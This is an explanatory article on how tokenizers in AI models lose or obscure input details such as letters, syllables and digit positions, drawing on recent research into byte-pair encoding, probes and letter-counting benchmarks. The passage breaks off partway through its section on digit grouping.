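# How input tokenization limits what an AI model can notice

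## What a tokenizer does, and how a detail can be lost or go unread

Neural networks compute with numbers, so any AI model that handles text, pictures, sound or measurements needs a tokenizer, a procedure that turns the raw input into numerical units, usually called tokens. In a language model, a token is a whole number that stands for a short string of characters. In a speech model, it may be the number of an entry in a learned list of sound fragments. In an image model, it is often a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for one patch, a small square of pixels. Designers normally fix the tokenizer before the model's training begins, and the model receives only what the tokenizer passes on from the input.

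*Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (Pickled ML, 2026) gives an example from the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5. The number 290 stands for " the", with its leading space, and 6602 stands for " token", so the phrase " the token" reaches the model as the sequence 290, 6602. The fixed list of all such pairs of text and number is the model's vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table of vectors, called embeddings, whose values are adjusted during training.

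Whole words and single characters both work badly as tokens, though either would be simpler. No list of words is long enough. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, noted that translation models of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. In a sample of 100 words from German training text that were outside the 50,000 most common, they found 56 compounds and 21 names, and people coin new compounds and names all the time. Single characters need only a tiny vocabulary, but they make the sequence long, which requires more computation and makes the model carry information over longer distances.

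Subword tokens are the compromise. They are frequent strings of characters, often a word or part of one, and each has its own number. A token averages about four bytes, according to the documentation for *tiktoken*, OpenAI's tokenizer software. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the attention step compares positions in the text with one another, so a 4,000-byte text involves about 16 million comparisons if it is processed as bytes and about one million if it is processed as tokens. A finite vocabulary also helps when the model writes, because it does so by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary.

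### Byte-pair encoding

Most language models get their subword vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, a decades-old compression method that Sennrich and colleagues adapted to words. Pickled ML still describes it as the dominant technique in 2026. The algorithm starts with single characters as its vocabulary. It counts every pair of neighbouring units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats the process for as many merges as the designer chooses.

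A toy corpus in Sennrich and colleagues' code listing contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. That makes ten different letters and 79 letters in all. Without the end-of-word marker that the original adds, and with ties going to the pair that turns up first, four merges run like this:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New entry | Units left in the corpus |
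|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 70 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 61 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 54 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 47 |

The vocabulary now has 14 entries. "Low" is a single token, "lower" is low + e + r, and "newest" is n + e + w + est. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in order, so "lowest", a word that isn't in the corpus, becomes low + est. The pair w + e starts with a count of 8, higher than l + o, but never merges because the first merge combines the e in "newest" with the s after it, reducing the count of w + e to 2. Token boundaries therefore depend on frequency and match grammatical boundaries only when the frequent pairs happen to line up with them.

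Real tokenizers run the same loop many more times. Sennrich and colleagues used up to 89,500 merges. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) examines four models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries.

### When two inputs become the same tokens

Let x be an input and T(x) the sequence of tokens that the tokenizer makes from it. The distinction between two different inputs x and x' is lost when T(x) = T(x'). The model computes its output from the tokens, so it produces the same output for both inputs, or the same probabilities over outputs if it samples at random. A bigger model, longer training or a cleverer prompt does not help. A distinction is unread when T(x) and T(x') differ but the model's answers do not reliably reflect the difference. Lost and unread distinctions look alike to someone who sees only the model's answers. The term "blind spot" covers both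 and means a class of differences that a model systematically fails to report.

Byte-pair encoding by itself loses nothing. Anyone who has the vocabulary can look up the string behind each token, join the strings and get the original text back. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) expresses this as D(T(x)) = x for every text x, where T is the tokenizer and D is the decoding function. It follows that two different texts cannot produce the same tokens. However, different token sequences can decode to the same text. Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*, counted 14 ways to build "hello" from entries in the vocabulary of one Qwen2 model. This does no harm to the input, since the tokenizer always picks the same one.

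A continuous signal, such as a sound wave or a temperature, can take any value in a range, but a finite set of tokens allows only a limited number of alternatives at each step. Quantization, which replaces a continuous value or vector with the nearest member of a finite set, therefore has to merge some inputs. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) surveys audio tokenizers in which an encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and a quantizer replaces that vector with entries from one or more codebooks, which are finite sets of learned vectors. With M codebooks of K entries each, at most K to the power M sounds can remain distinct at each step.

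The general result behind all this is the data processing inequality: no processing of a signal can add information about what the signal came from. To put it in symbols, treat the input X as a random quantity and let Y be the model's answer. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowledge of Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If the answer depends on the input only through the tokens, then

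I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;T(X)).

A model's answer can't contain more information about the input than the tokens do. According to *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026), information disappears when "different messages converge to the same message".

Suppose a thermometer reports tenths of a degree, and a tokenizer sorts its readings into one-degree bins and gives every reading in a bin the same token. Readings of 20.2 and 20.4 both become the token for 20 to 21 degrees. If the twenty readings from 20.0 to 21.9 are equally likely, a reading carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, but its token carries only one bit, because it identifies only which of the two bins the reading fell in. A model could still print "20.4 degrees", but it would do so as often when the reading was 20.2 as when it was 20.4.

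The inequality applies to the input as a whole, so the model may still be able to infer a merged detail from the rest of the input. For example, if the same prompt contains a reading from a second, finer thermometer, the model may guess the tenths quite well. But that guess relies on the second reading, so it will be wrong whenever the two thermometers disagree.

The letters of "strawberry" are a different case, because tokenization preserves them but the model may not read them. Suppose a vocabulary splits the word into "straw" and "berry" and numbers these 4021 and 9377. A short program can look up the two numbers in the vocabulary, recover all ten letters and count three r's. But the model receives only the vectors that the numbers select, without the table that shows how each entry is spelled. It has to learn the spellings from its training text, for instance from passages where people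 spell words out. If it hasn't learned a spelling well enough, that detail goes unread, which can lead to the well-known mistakes in counting letters.

If a distinction is lost before it reaches the model, someone has to change the tokenizer or the steps before it, or supply the detail another way, such as by typing the exact temperature into the prompt. If the distinction reaches the model but goes unread, further training may be enough, as may a prompt that separates the letters or a tool that looks up the detail.

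### Information that is present and out of reach

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer can work out the letters of "strawberry" from its tokens, so the measure is a poor guide to what an actual model can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure for observers with limited computing power. Its motivating example is an intercepted message encrypted using RSA with a known public key. An observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt the message, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with anything the observer wants to know, such as an opponent's plans. In practice, a reader can learn a good deal from the plain text and next to nothing from the encrypted text.

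Their definition starts from a family V of predictors available to the observer, for example all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Let Z be the detail in question. H_V(Z) is the lowest average loss that any member of V achieves when it has to predict Z without seeing the tokens, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. H_V(Z|T(X)) is the lowest average loss with the tokens in hand. The usable information is the improvement:

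I_V(T(X) → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|T(X)).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family the two can differ, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the typical case, in which the data contain a detail in a form too nonlinear for linear predictors to use. For example, suppose two tokens are each +1 or −1 at random, and the detail is whether they agree. The pair determines the answer, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear classifier can only weight the two tokens and add them, which does no better than random guessing, so the usable information is zero. If the classifier also receives the product of the two tokens as a third input, it gains no new information in Shannon's sense. But the product is +1 when the tokens agree and −1 when they differ, so the classifier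 can now read the answer directly, and the usable information rises to one bit.

So computation can create usable information, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure violates the data processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend this argument in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, where they treat the claim that deterministic processing cannot increase information as an apparent paradox that disappears once the observer's computing power is limited. But no model, however good, can recover a lost distinction. Xu and colleagues prove that if two quantities are statistically independent, the usable information between them is zero for every family V. In the thermometer example, the tenths are independent of the bin, so no predictor of any size can extract them from it.

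The measure describes the best network in a family, and a trained model is usually not the best one. A model may therefore fail to read a detail either because no network in its family could or because its training didn't teach it to. More training can fix only the second problem, and it may be hard to know in advance which problem a model has.

### Losses before the tokenizer

Many systems change the input before the tokenizer runs. This preprocessing is easy to overlook, because the tokenizer proper may be perfectly reversible while the pipeline around it is not. Some examples:

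- Lowercasing turns both "US" and "us" into "us".
- Unicode normalization replaces characters by standard equivalents. One common form turns the superscript ² into an ordinary 2, so "5²" and "52" become the same string.
- Resizing a picture to half its width and height averages each block of four pixels. A fine black-and-white checkerboard and a plain grey square can both come out as the same grey.
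- Resampling a recording to 16,000 values per second requires a filter that removes everything above 8,000 hertz. A recording with a faint whistle at 10,000 hertz then becomes the same as one without it.

Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Foundations of Tokenization* that steps that lose information often enter through implementation decisions, in tokenizers that appear reversible in theory. They list stripping accents, removing punctuation and standardizing whitespace. They also include the "unknown" token, which some tokenizers substitute for any character outside their alphabet, making all such characters identical. These losses also affect training. If two texts each make up 40% of a corpus and share the same tokens, the model in effect trains on one text that makes up 80%, and a decoder with fixed rules has to assign all 80% to a single string.

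Timor and colleagues say that merging inputs in this way "is not necessarily problematic" and that practitioners have long done it. That seems fair for a search engine that ignores capitals, but it is less fair for a model that reads Python code, where the number of spaces at the start of a line can change what a program does. From here on, T therefore covers the whole path from raw input to tokens, including preprocessing.

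### Three tests

To find out whether a detail is lost or unread, one can check whether two inputs that differ in that detail produce the same tokens, whether a probe can recover the detail from inside the model, and whether the model answers correctly.

Comparing tokens is the easiest way to check whether a detail is lost, and the only way to prove that it is. The check runs two inputs that differ only in that detail through the full pipeline and compares the resulting tokens. If the tokens match, the detail has been lost for that pair. If they differ, the detail has got past the tokenizer, but the model may or may not use it. When tokens are continuous vectors, as image patches often are, a mismatch is even weaker evidence that the model uses the detail, because the difference may be only in a late decimal place.

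A related check is the round trip, which involves encoding a text, decoding it and looking for changes. Timor and colleagues ran 100-character openings of news articles through five tokenizers. Four returned the original texts, but the one from the small model vicuna-68m did not. Timor and colleagues count this as a failure to keep inputs distinct, but a failed round trip doesn't prove that. A decoder that inserts a stray space would fail even if no two inputs had the same token sequence. The four passes also cover only the sampled texts.

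A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) used probes to test whether a subword token such as "star" contains the letter t. If a probe succeeds on examples it was not trained on, the vectors contain information correlated with the property, which may not be the property itself. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) found that word length alone predicted the right count 43.9% of the time in their first letter-counting task, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer, because a letter can hardly occur three times in a short word. When they compared their probes with predictors that used only surface features like this, the probes did better in only 2 of 16 models. A flexible probe can also learn a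 task by itself, with little help from the model. To guard against this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced extra tasks that only the probe could have learned. If a probe does well on those too, its results are weak evidence about the model.

A failed probe is even harder to interpret, because the detail may be in another layer or in a form that the probe cannot use. Hiraoka and Inui could not extract letters from embeddings with a linear probe and had to switch to a small neural network. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, internal vectors steered the model's output even though three decoding methods had failed to find the answer in those vectors. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a detail was lost, and comparing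 tokens is the better way to establish that. If a probe finds a supposedly lost detail, something else in the input must be revealing it.

If a model answers correctly much more often than guessing would, on inputs that differ only in the detail, then the detail reached the model and the model read it. Without such matched inputs, a correct answer may come from context or from having met the same question in training. A wrong answer shows a blind spot, but not whether the detail was lost or went unread. It may also result from how the question was asked. Acharya and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, larger models tended to continue the sentence instead of answering the question.

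A probe is most informative when it succeeds where the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model lists of six name-and-task pairs and then asked for the task belonging to one name. The fully trained model got 272 of 400 trials wrong, and on 225 of those a probe recovered the right task. The right answer may still be present in the model's output scores in such cases, so the result does not show that the model lost it along the way. The paper illustrates this with a small example. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1, the internal state equals Z, and the model scores its two options as 0 and Z − 2. The first option always wins, so the model is wrong whenever Z is 1, although a probe of the state is always right. The second score is still −2 or −1 depending on Z, so the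 final scores fully preserve the answer. Comparing the probe with the model's answer can therefore establish that a distinction went unread, but not at which step the reading failed.

Intervention provides somewhat stronger evidence than decoding alone. In a related set of trials, Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed the model's internal state towards the answer that the probe had decoded. This corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push of the same size corrected 21. The information was evidently in a form that the rest of the network could use, but the experiment does not show whether the model uses that same direction without intervention.

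## Letters inside subword tokens

A person counting the r's in "strawberry" can look at the ten letters one by one, but a language model that receives the word as "straw" and "berry" has only two vectors to work with. Models became known for answering that the word has two r's. Yank-Jacobs (2026) writes in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* that most models of the 2024 generation got letter counts wrong about half the time. The popular explanation is that a model can't count letters because the letters never appear in its input.

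The tokens in a text determine how many times each letter occurs in it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that this number is the sum of the letter's occurrences in each token. If "strawberry" is split into "straw" and "berry", for example, the first token has one r and the second has two, which makes three. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add up the stored values, without receiving the letters as separate units. To answer correctly, it has to have learned how many r's each token contains, add these numbers up and output the result, and it can fail at any of these steps.

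Finding a letter's position in a word takes more knowledge than counting how often the letter occurs. If the first letter of "strawberry" has position 0, the last r has position 8. To work this out from the tokens "straw" and "berry", a model needs the length of the first token (5) and the position of the last r within the second (3). So it must have learned the order of the letters in a token as well as which letters the token contains.

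### Counting letters and finding them

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested both skills on strings of four to ten characters, sampled from a large text collection. Models were asked how often a letter occurs in a word (s occurs four times in "mississippi"), how many different letters a word has ("balloon" has five), and where a letter first or last occurs. The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-turbo, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-7B. All date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are for older systems. The prompt allowed only a number as the answer, which kept the models from spelling out the word first.

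The table gives the average accuracy over the seven models and the average correlation between a correct answer and each of four properties of the question. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and a negative correlation means accuracy falls as the property increases.

| Task | Accuracy | Word length | Correct answer | Number of tokens | Length of the token with the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
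| Count a letter | 77.3% | −0.209 | −0.307 | −0.048 | – |
| Count different letters | 48.0% | −0.383 | −0.233 | −0.143 | – |
| Find first position | 43.6% | −0.185 | −0.306 | 0.000 | −0.230 |
| Find last position | 32.4% | −0.185 | 0.071 | −0.039 | −0.148 |

The strawberry question thus belongs to the easiest of the four tasks, counting letters. GPT-4o, the best of the models, got 89.5% of the letter counts and 63.1% of the last positions right. Mistral-7B got 71.7% and 15.9%.

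However, these accuracies are hard to compare directly. Most letters in a short word appear only once, so a model that always answered "one" would probably do quite well at counting, while a letter in a ten-letter word could be in any of ten positions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which the correct count was equally often 1, 2 or 3. Open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models answered "1" in the great majority of cases. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the contrast suggests that the 77% is partly due to how often the correct count is one.

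In the letter-counting task, the number of tokens in a word had almost no relationship with accuracy. The number of times the letter occurred had a much stronger one, with models making more errors when the letter occurred more often. These correlations are a problem for the popular explanation that models miscount because tokens hide the letters. If that were the whole difficulty, words split into more tokens should be easier, because the pieces are shorter and closer to single letters.

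Tokens seem to matter more when models are asked for a letter's position. The longer the token that contained the letter, the worse the models did at finding it. For GPT-4o, this was the strongest correlation of all the properties tested, at −0.245 for the first position and −0.259 for the last. Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens obscure where a character is. But the effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in correctness. Averaged over all seven models, the letter's position was a better predictor than token length in the first-position task. Some of the weaker models also appear to have been guessing at last positions. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo were right far more often when the letter was near the end of the word. Uzan and Pinter found that models tend to name too late a position in this task, and such a guess is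 correct whenever the letter comes late.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 2,007 words that models had to find under spelling constraints. Success correlated with word length at −0.446 when the number of tokens was held constant, but with the number of tokens at only −0.110 when word length was held constant.

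Neither result rules out tokenization as a cause. Every word in these comparisons went through a subword tokenizer, so the data can show that splitting a word into three tokens is no better than splitting it into two, but they can't show what would happen if the model received the letters themselves. A correlation near zero may also hide two effects that cancel out, since shorter tokens may be easier to spell but there are more of them to add up. The evidence better fits a narrower version of the popular explanation, in which tokens make the order and position of letters hard to read and their presence somewhat less hard.

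### How models learn spellings they never see

Ordinary text rarely mentions the letters in a word, because readers can see them. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) compare this with common-sense facts, which people also leave out because everyone knows them. Each token always stands for the same letters, but a model learns from the surrounding text, which reveals very little about them.

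To study how letter skills develop, Cosma and colleagues trained small transformers with about 10 million parameters on 19 artificial tasks. Seven tasks manipulate whole words, such as removing every second word of a sentence. The other twelve manipulate characters, such as deleting every r or writing the sentence backwards. None of the 19 tasks involves counting. Each vocabulary consisted of single characters and random strings of one fixed length (four, six or eight characters), and vocabulary size ranged from 256 to 32,768 entries. When a task changed the characters in a word, the tokenizer encoded the result as single characters. The training examples therefore contained indirect evidence about spelling, because the same word appeared as one token in the input and as a string of characters in the output.

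The models learned the word tasks easily. On the character tasks, their accuracy stayed low for a long time during training and then rose abruptly. The rise came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. In some settings where a modified model already did reasonably well, their accuracy was still zero.

Cosma and colleagues explain the sudden rise using percolation theory, which describes how a network becomes connected as links are added at random. One set of points in the network stands for tokens and another for characters, and the model gradually learns links between them. At first the links form small, separate clusters. Past a critical number of links the clusters join up, and what the model has learned about some tokens begins to carry over to others. The theory predicts that the rise should come after a number of training steps proportional to

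√(|V| × k),

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary and k is the number of characters per token. Going from 256 entries to 32,768 multiplies |V| by 128, so the rise should come about 11 times later. Doubling the length of the tokens should delay it by about 41%. When Cosma and colleagues divided the training steps by this quantity, the rises for different vocabularies lined up. That is good evidence for the scaling rule, although a different mechanism could produce the same rule.

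They also propose adding a small network, with about one million parameters, that reads the characters of each token and their order. The main model uses this network's output through attention while still reading and writing ordinary tokens. In effect, it no longer has to infer spellings that a lookup table could supply. With this addition, the character skills appeared early in training, and neither vocabulary size nor token length made much difference. The change also helped on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, where the unmodified model failed to learn the spelling of its tokens. These models were very small, however, and Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs testing at larger scale.

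Large models learn a good deal about spelling from ordinary text. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, looked for the sources of this knowledge. They trained small models on altered text and trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. They compared tokens of equal length so that a probe couldn't rely on long tokens containing more letters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe was right 66.7% of the time for their main model, a small GPT-style network trained on English web text, and 84.0% for GPT-J, a larger public model.

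One source of information about letters is the tokenizer's merge rules. If byte-pair encoding merges b and c early, a token ending in b will seldom come right before a token starting with c in the same word, because the tokenizer would usually have joined the two letters. So a model that learns which tokens follow which also learns something about the letters at their edges. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano trained a model on text in which they had replaced every letter at random, using a tokenizer with merge rules they had designed. The probe reached 62.4% accuracy even though the text had no English spelling left to learn. When they also swapped the tokens at random, which destroyed the patterns at token boundaries, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

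English spelling provides another clue because it restricts which letters can follow one another. For example, "tch" usually comes after a short vowel. Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces without any merge rules, so that "enterprise" became ent + erp + ris + e. The probe did no better than guessing on pieces at the start of a word, but it was right 80.3% of the time on later pieces.

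Meaning and grammar contribute somewhat less. Words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both letters and a sense of sliding, so their embeddings may end up close together. When Sato and Sasano tested the probe on letter pairs absent from the probe's own training data, accuracy dropped from 61.2% to between 57% and 58%. Removing grammatical endings such as "-ed" from the training text lowered accuracy by 3 points, and removing endings such as "-ly" and "-tion" as well lowered it by 3.9.

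The probe also did much better on short tokens, scoring 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more. This agrees with Uzan and Pinter's finding that letters in long tokens are difficult. The knowledge is also patchy, since even the probe of GPT-J got one in six of these yes-or-no questions wrong. Sato and Sasano could not rule out that the web text contained some explicit spellings. They studied only English and only small models, so the mix of sources may differ in larger ones.

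### Tracking characters to break a line

A model can get quite good at working with characters it doesn't receive if this helps it predict its training text. Much of the text on the internet has lines of a fixed width, as in old emails and source code. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

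In one of their examples, the text has a width of 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With the space before it and the full stop after it, the word needs ten characters, so it doesn't fit and the model predicts a line break. The computation goes roughly as follows:

- The embedding of each token contains information about how long the token is.
- Attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier tokens, estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They start from the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, and correct this if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.
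- Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left. Several heads share the work, since one of them alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.
- Later layers compare the remaining room with the length of the word that the model is about to write.

Gurnee and colleagues then altered the count inside the model and found that the model uses it to predict line breaks. When they replaced the internal vectors for 42 characters with the average vectors for another count, the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. When they deleted the part of the vectors that holds the count, the model got worse at predicting line breaks, with little effect on other predictions.

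Some open models also have this skill. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the test with open models on text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B placed 77.9% of the line breaks correctly and Pythia-410m placed 63.8%, but GPT-2-XL placed only 19.7%, despite being larger than Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from how much formatted text was in the models' training data. This seems plausible, but T-Tech did not retrain any models to check.

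Line breaking requires only the lengths of tokens, so it is weak evidence of whether the model has learned which letters they contain. The count is also approximate, since probes of Claude 3.5 Haiku's early layers were typically off by about five characters, too large an error for counting r's. Still, the model does add up a property of its tokens that it never receives directly, much as the proposition about letter counts requires. The difference probably comes from training, because wrapped text gives the model practice at counting characters on every line, while few texts require it to count the r's in a word.

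### Rhymes and syllables

Spelling also affects what a text model can learn about sound. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained probes to tell from a model's internal vectors whether two words rhyme. They used only rhymes whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", so that the probes could not rely on matching endings. They then inserted slashes between the letters, which forces an ordinary tokenizer to encode each letter separately.

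The slashes made the probes more accurate at almost every depth tested in all six models. The best result rose from 72.4% to 83.9% for GPT-neo-2.7B and from 79.8% to 85.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The main exception was the input layer of the three largest models, where the slashes lowered accuracy. At that layer, the vector the probe reads contains information only from the last token, and not yet from the other letters.

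Liao and Shi also measured how closely tokens line up with syllables. Their distance is the share of gaps between letters where either the tokens or the syllables have a boundary, but not both. "Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal. If the tokenizer splits it into mus + ical, the two splits differ at three of the six gaps, so the distance is 0.5. In most of the models, probes predicted the number of syllables better when the distance was zero than when it was above 0.25. This is only a correlation, and badly aligned words are also more often words that many languages share, so something else about such words may make them difficult.

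Better information in the vectors did not automatically lead to better answers. When Liao and Shi asked models directly whether words rhyme, inserting slashes didn't reliably help. But they improved Llama-3.1-8B's rhyming, syllable counting and pronunciation by training it further on 4,200 examples, some of which included phonetic transcriptions. The model lost about one percentage point on each of two general tests. So the model could still learn about sound, though the tokenizer made this harder.

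### Writing the letters out

Letter counting has little practical use, but other tasks also depend on single characters. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) collects ten of them. Models had to reconstruct a text from a log of keystrokes, encode and decode ciphers, convert DNA and protein sequences, repair text with scanning errors, mask digits in phone and card numbers, align tables, read tree diagrams, navigate maps made of characters, judge positions in the board game Gomoku, and compare two pictures made of characters. On a Gomoku board, a single token may cover several squares, so the model has to work out where each stone is. The tasks otherwise require little reasoning, which makes it easier to attribute errors to how the model handles characters.

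Hou and colleagues tested nine models, some of which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort. Table alignment is scored as an alignment rate, and the picture comparison is scored with F1, which combines missed and false differences and has a maximum of 1. The other scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

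| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% |
| Scanning errors | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% |
| Gomoku, diagonal lines | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% |
| Comparing two pictures | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Table alignment | 41% | 24% | 34% | 59% |

Reasoning helps because the model writes out the characters of a token one at a time. Each character becomes a separate token, which the model can then read like any other input. This only works if the model has learned the token's spelling, and it uses many more tokens. For Gomoku, DeepSeek-R1 used about 13,800 tokens per question, compared with 2,200 for DeepSeek-V3. The comparison between the two settings of o4-mini best isolates the effect of reasoning, because only the amount of reasoning changes.

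GPT-5, the newest of the nine models, still reproduced only 40% of the cipher texts exactly, although its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, so it often got just a few characters wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was worse than DeepSeek-V3 at aligning tables. Small models gained little from reasoning, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse on most tasks than a comparable model without that training.

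Hou and colleagues also report that too much reasoning can hurt performance. When they forced the same 7-billion-parameter model to reason for longer, its performance on biological sequences improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. But this is one small model on one task, and in the main test it solved none of these problems exactly. For o4-mini, more reasoning improved the scores on every task.

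Evidence on models from 2026 is mostly anecdotal. TechRadar (2026) reported that on April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could now count the r's in "strawberry", and that users promptly got a wrong answer when they asked about "cranberry". Both words have three r's, two of them in "berry", so a model that reliably combined the letters of its tokens should have handled both. In June, Yank-Jacobs reported that Google's AI Overview still found P's in the word "Google". But when the AI company Opper put the strawberry question to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all four answered correctly. Claude Fable 5 added that the question was a famous test case. That fame makes the word a poor test now, because a model may have learned the answer without getting any better at spelling.

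### Is the problem tokenization or counting?

Models also miscount things that have tokens of their own. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. The models were almost always correct up to a certain length and almost always wrong soon after it. The median limit was 50 items, Claude Fable 5's was 317, and the best model's was 627.

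The way the items were written somewhat affected how many a model could count. One leading model could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, however, differences between models explained 77% of the variation in the counting limit (on a logarithmic scale), while the way of writing explained 6%. The way of writing mattered more in a smaller group of six open models with similar limits, where it explained 30%.

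Studies of word lists also find that tokens explain little. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted lists of random strings 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately than the comparison lists, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have outweighed any harm from the extra tokens. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) found that accuracy depends on the kind of item listed, even with controls for tokenization, but it accepts that tokenization strongly influences letter counting.

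Models also appear to compute a count and then fail to output it. Using probes, Datta and colleagues found letter counts in the early and middle layers of models that answered wrongly. By copying internal vectors from one prompt into another, they also found that a few components in the last layers made the correct answer less likely. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found much the same when small Llama and Qwen models counted repeated words. A probe could recover the correct count almost perfectly, but a block late in the network overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. Disabling the block changed the wrong answer, though not necessarily to the correct one, so the block does influence the error.

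These results fit the view that letters go unread, and they suggest that some models fail after working out the spelling. The evidence is weaker for letters than for repeated words. Longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so the probes may have relied partly on word length.

Difficulty with counting can't fully explain the strawberry error, because the numbers are so small. In *The Position Curse* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy, and the 9-billion-parameter version made no mistakes. A model that can do this should be able to count three r's among ten letters if it has the letters as separate items. The study also found that models have trouble locating the last few items of a list, even when they can count its items. So the low scores for last positions in Uzan and Pinter's test may partly reflect a general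 difficulty with positions near the end, which would exist even without subword tokens.

The effect of reasoning also helps to separate the two explanations. Reasoning improved results on most of the character tasks in Hou and colleagues' test, but when Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, the median change in how far they could count was zero, even though reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They attribute this to models being unable to link a running total to a particular place in a row of identical items. With a word, a model can avoid this problem by writing out the letters and numbering them. Tokenization is therefore the more likely cause of errors on short words, at least in models that can count short lists. For a string of several hundred letters, most models would probably lose count even if every letter had its own token.

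## Numbers split into groups of digits

A digit's value depends on how many digits follow it. The first 8 in 8302080 means eight million because six digits come after it. To add two numbers, a model has to know the position of each digit. With letters, too, models had more trouble with position than with counting. Where the tokenizer splits a number affects how easily the model can work out each digit's position.

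Early designers left the cuts to byte-pair encoding. As Singh and Strouse (2024) show in *Tokenization counts*, GPT-3's vocabulary had tokens for some three-digit strings but not for others, with no clear pattern, so two numbers of the same length could split differently. Many newer tokenizers follow a fixed rule instead:

- One digit per token. The first Llama models, Mistral and Qwen use this rule.
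- Groups of three from the left, with any remaining digits at the end, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 do this. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama models also have a token for every number of one to three digits.
- Groups of three from the right, as in 1, 234 and 567. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) chose this for the 400-billion-parameter model that they describe in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, and they cite Singh and Strouse as the reason.

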